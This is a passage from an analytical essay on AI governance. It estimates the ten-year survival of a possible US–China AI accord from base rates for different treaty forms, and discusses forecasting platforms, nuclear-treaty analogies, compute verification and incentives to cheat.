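The weights are judgements, but recent diplomacy gives some guidance. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and narrower cooperation possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, a set of expert comments, expected little agreement. The leaders then agreed on a channel and a dialogue, and two months later on a principle about military AI. That suggests a weight of perhaps 60% on a declaration, 20% on a suppliers' group, and 10% each on a ban and a compute limit. Using the lower bound of 93% for the ban, ten-year survival is

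0.10 × 56% + 0.10 × 93% + 0.20 × 94% + 0.60 × 90% = 5.6% + 9.3% + 18.8% + 54.0% = 87.7%.

Replacing the lower bound for the ban with 100% would add only 0.7 points. The next table repeats the calculation with equal weights, and with weights that assume a serious AI incident has frightened both governments into accepting limits.

| Weights | Compute limit | Ban | Suppliers' group | Declaration | Five-year survival | Ten-year survival |
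|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent diplomacy | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 93% | 88% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 91% | 83% |
| After a serious scare | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 83% | 71% |

The ten-year estimate varies by 17 points, almost entirely because of the weight given to the compute limit. The ban, the suppliers' group and the declaration have similar survival rates, so it hardly matters how a forecaster divides the remaining weight among them. Every ten points of weight moved from those three to the compute limit lowers the estimate by about 3.6 points.

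The result also depends on what counts as an ending. If only withdrawals count as endings for the compute limit, its ten-year survival rises to 82%, and the three sets of weights give 90%, 90% and 86%. Most of the disagreement between the forecasts therefore comes from how expiry and replacement are counted. The 90% for declarations already leaves out informal groups that became formal, because turning an AI declaration into a treaty would hardly be a failure.

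### Why averaging the rates gives a different answer

Averaging the four ending rates before applying the survival formula understates survival. With equal weights, the average rate is about 2.05% a year, which gives ten-year survival of 81%, compared with 83% from averaging the four survival probabilities. Over thirty years the gap grows, with 54% from the averaged rate and 63% from the averaged probabilities.

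The accord will take one form and keep it, so it will not face the average of the rates every year. If it is a fragile compute limit, it will probably end early, so an accord that survives ten years is more likely than at the start to be one of the durable kinds. With equal weights, the chance that it is a compute limit falls from 25% at the start to 17% if it survives ten years and 7% if it survives thirty. The expected ending rate also falls the longer the accord survives, which an average taken at the start misses.

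The survival probability exp(−ht) is a convex function of the rate h, so the average of the survival probabilities is at least as high as the survival probability at the average rate. Forecasters who do not know the accord's form should average the probabilities, not the rates.

### Forecasts of whether there will be an accord

Published forecasts on AI agreements mostly estimate the chance that governments will conclude one. In mid-2026, 49 forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In the summer of 2025, forecasters put the chance at 16–19% by 2030 and 25–30% by 2035.

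A nearly identical Metaculus question, on whether the two countries would sign such a treaty, had forecasts of 26% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. It had only two forecasters, compared with 140 for the other question, so the difference in forecasts is probably noise, although signing a treaty is also easier than becoming a party to it.

These numbers estimate the chance that an accord is reached, and the survival figures estimate how long it would last, so the two can be multiplied. If the chance of a US–China limit before 2029 is 9%, and such a limit has a 56% chance of lasting ten years, the chance of both is about 5%. This assumes that the accord takes effect when the governments conclude it. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* estimates that a signed agreement would take about four years, but that estimate starts from a moment when governments are already alarmed.

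The multiplication also leaves out a selection effect. One work discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in limiting the spread of weapons. It considers a similar basis for an AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like. If that is right, the US and China would agree to a limit only once both governments wanted one, so the limit might last longer than today's relations suggest, at least until those views changed.

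### Can nuclear and environmental records say anything about AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works and lists the usual criticisms of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of arms, AI is a general-purpose technology. It is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly. According to the review, researchers can learn from the nuclear case even if the two are not closely similar, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what fails and examples of ambitious proposals.

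That is a good defence of borrowing ideas, but a base rate applies to a new case only if the cases it was drawn from are similar in the ways that matter. The objections therefore have to be answered one by one.

The figure for a compute limit rests on only six endings, so its 95% interval runs from 28% to 81%. With the "serious scare" weights, the two ends of that interval give 54% and 86% instead of 71%, a wider spread than the one between the three sets of weights. With the "recent diplomacy" weights the range is only 85% to 90%, because the compute limit counts for so little. A small sample is a reason to report a wide range, but it does not make an unaided guess any better. The sample is also a little more relevant than it looks, because the United States, which made both withdrawals from the nuclear treaties, would be a party to the new accord too.

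Inspection rules for chemical weapons from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have barely changed, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. But they put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in their draft, after a little over four years.

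The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to reach 10²². A fixed cap could therefore stay formally in force after it had stopped restraining anyone.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research on AI algorithms as well, which they say is normally a bad idea. They would also let the head of the accord's technical body tighten the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. But China or the United States could veto a lower threshold, whereas no single member of the Montreal Protocol can block faster cuts.

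A forecaster who thinks treaties end sooner in a fast-moving field can raise the ending rates. Doubling all four lowers ten-year survival from 71–88% to 53–78%. The records contain no evidence that two is the right multiplier, so the forecaster should state it as an assumption.

**Software is harder to inspect than missiles, so most proposals would inspect the hardware.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues would combine supply records, power data, intelligence and whistleblowers to find the chips. Intrusive monitoring also has precedents. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years.

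Finding the chips is easier than establishing what they are being used for. A missile at a factory gate is either banned or not, but the same cluster can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell training from ordinary use, and say that remote methods are at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how governments could monitor known computers as an open research question. Physical access also raises the problem Coe and Vaynman described, because the inspected machines may hold a country's most valuable software.

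Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the members inspected each other 95% of the time. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did. The team recommends continuous remote monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services, with visits when something looks wrong. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have tended not to demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector.

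The draft by Scher and colleagues is weak on this point. It requires the council's consensus for a short-notice inspection, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. To compensate, both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts and receive all the accord's data.

Pay is another practical problem. International inspectors earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

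How good does detection have to be? *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a limit that special hardware on the chips would help to enforce. It finds that a government would need odds of about three to one of winning the AI race before cheating looked worthwhile. The figure follows if keeping the accord is worth 1, winning the race 1.5 and losing it 0, and if a race brings a 10% risk of a catastrophe that is also worth 0. Cheating then pays only if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

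p × 0.9 × 1.5 > 1, or p > 74%.

Fast detection helps because it gives the other side time to catch up, which lowers p. But the conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. A government that valued winning at 2 would cheat if its chance of winning was above 56%, and one that also saw no risk of catastrophe would cheat above 50%. The model shows what an accord would need to hold, but gives little indication of how likely governments are to provide it.

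**An AI accord would have to restrict private companies.** The INF Treaty banned missiles that governments owned, but companies made the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol phased out and the machine tools on COCOM's list, and governments controlled both through domestic law. AI developers might be easier to police in one respect, because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all. Some companies may also welcome limits. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

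In the same precedents, Toshiba Machine deceived the Japanese government, and foam makers in ten Chinese provinces used a banned chemical that China had reported as phased out. Private actors therefore affect how well an agreement is kept more than how long it lasts. A company could break an accord's terms while the accord stayed in force and both governments acted in good faith.

### What a forecaster should report

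A forecast of this kind needs to state a range, the outcome it refers to, and the weights. For example: "If the United States and China conclude an AI accord and it takes effect, the chance that it is still formally in force ten years later is about 55–90%. Expiry or replacement of a compute limit counts as an ending. The weight on a compute limit ranges from 10% to 60%."

The range is wider than the 71–88% from the weights alone because it allows for the small number of nuclear treaties and for a faster pace of change. It is not a 95% interval, since no sampling procedure produced the weights or the doubled rates.

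Estimating whether the accord will restrain anyone requires a separate, lower figure, since many of the organizations that Gray classified survived without functioning. A forecast that starts at signature also has to be lower. Stating the weights lets readers who think a compute limit is much more or less likely substitute their own weights and recalculate.
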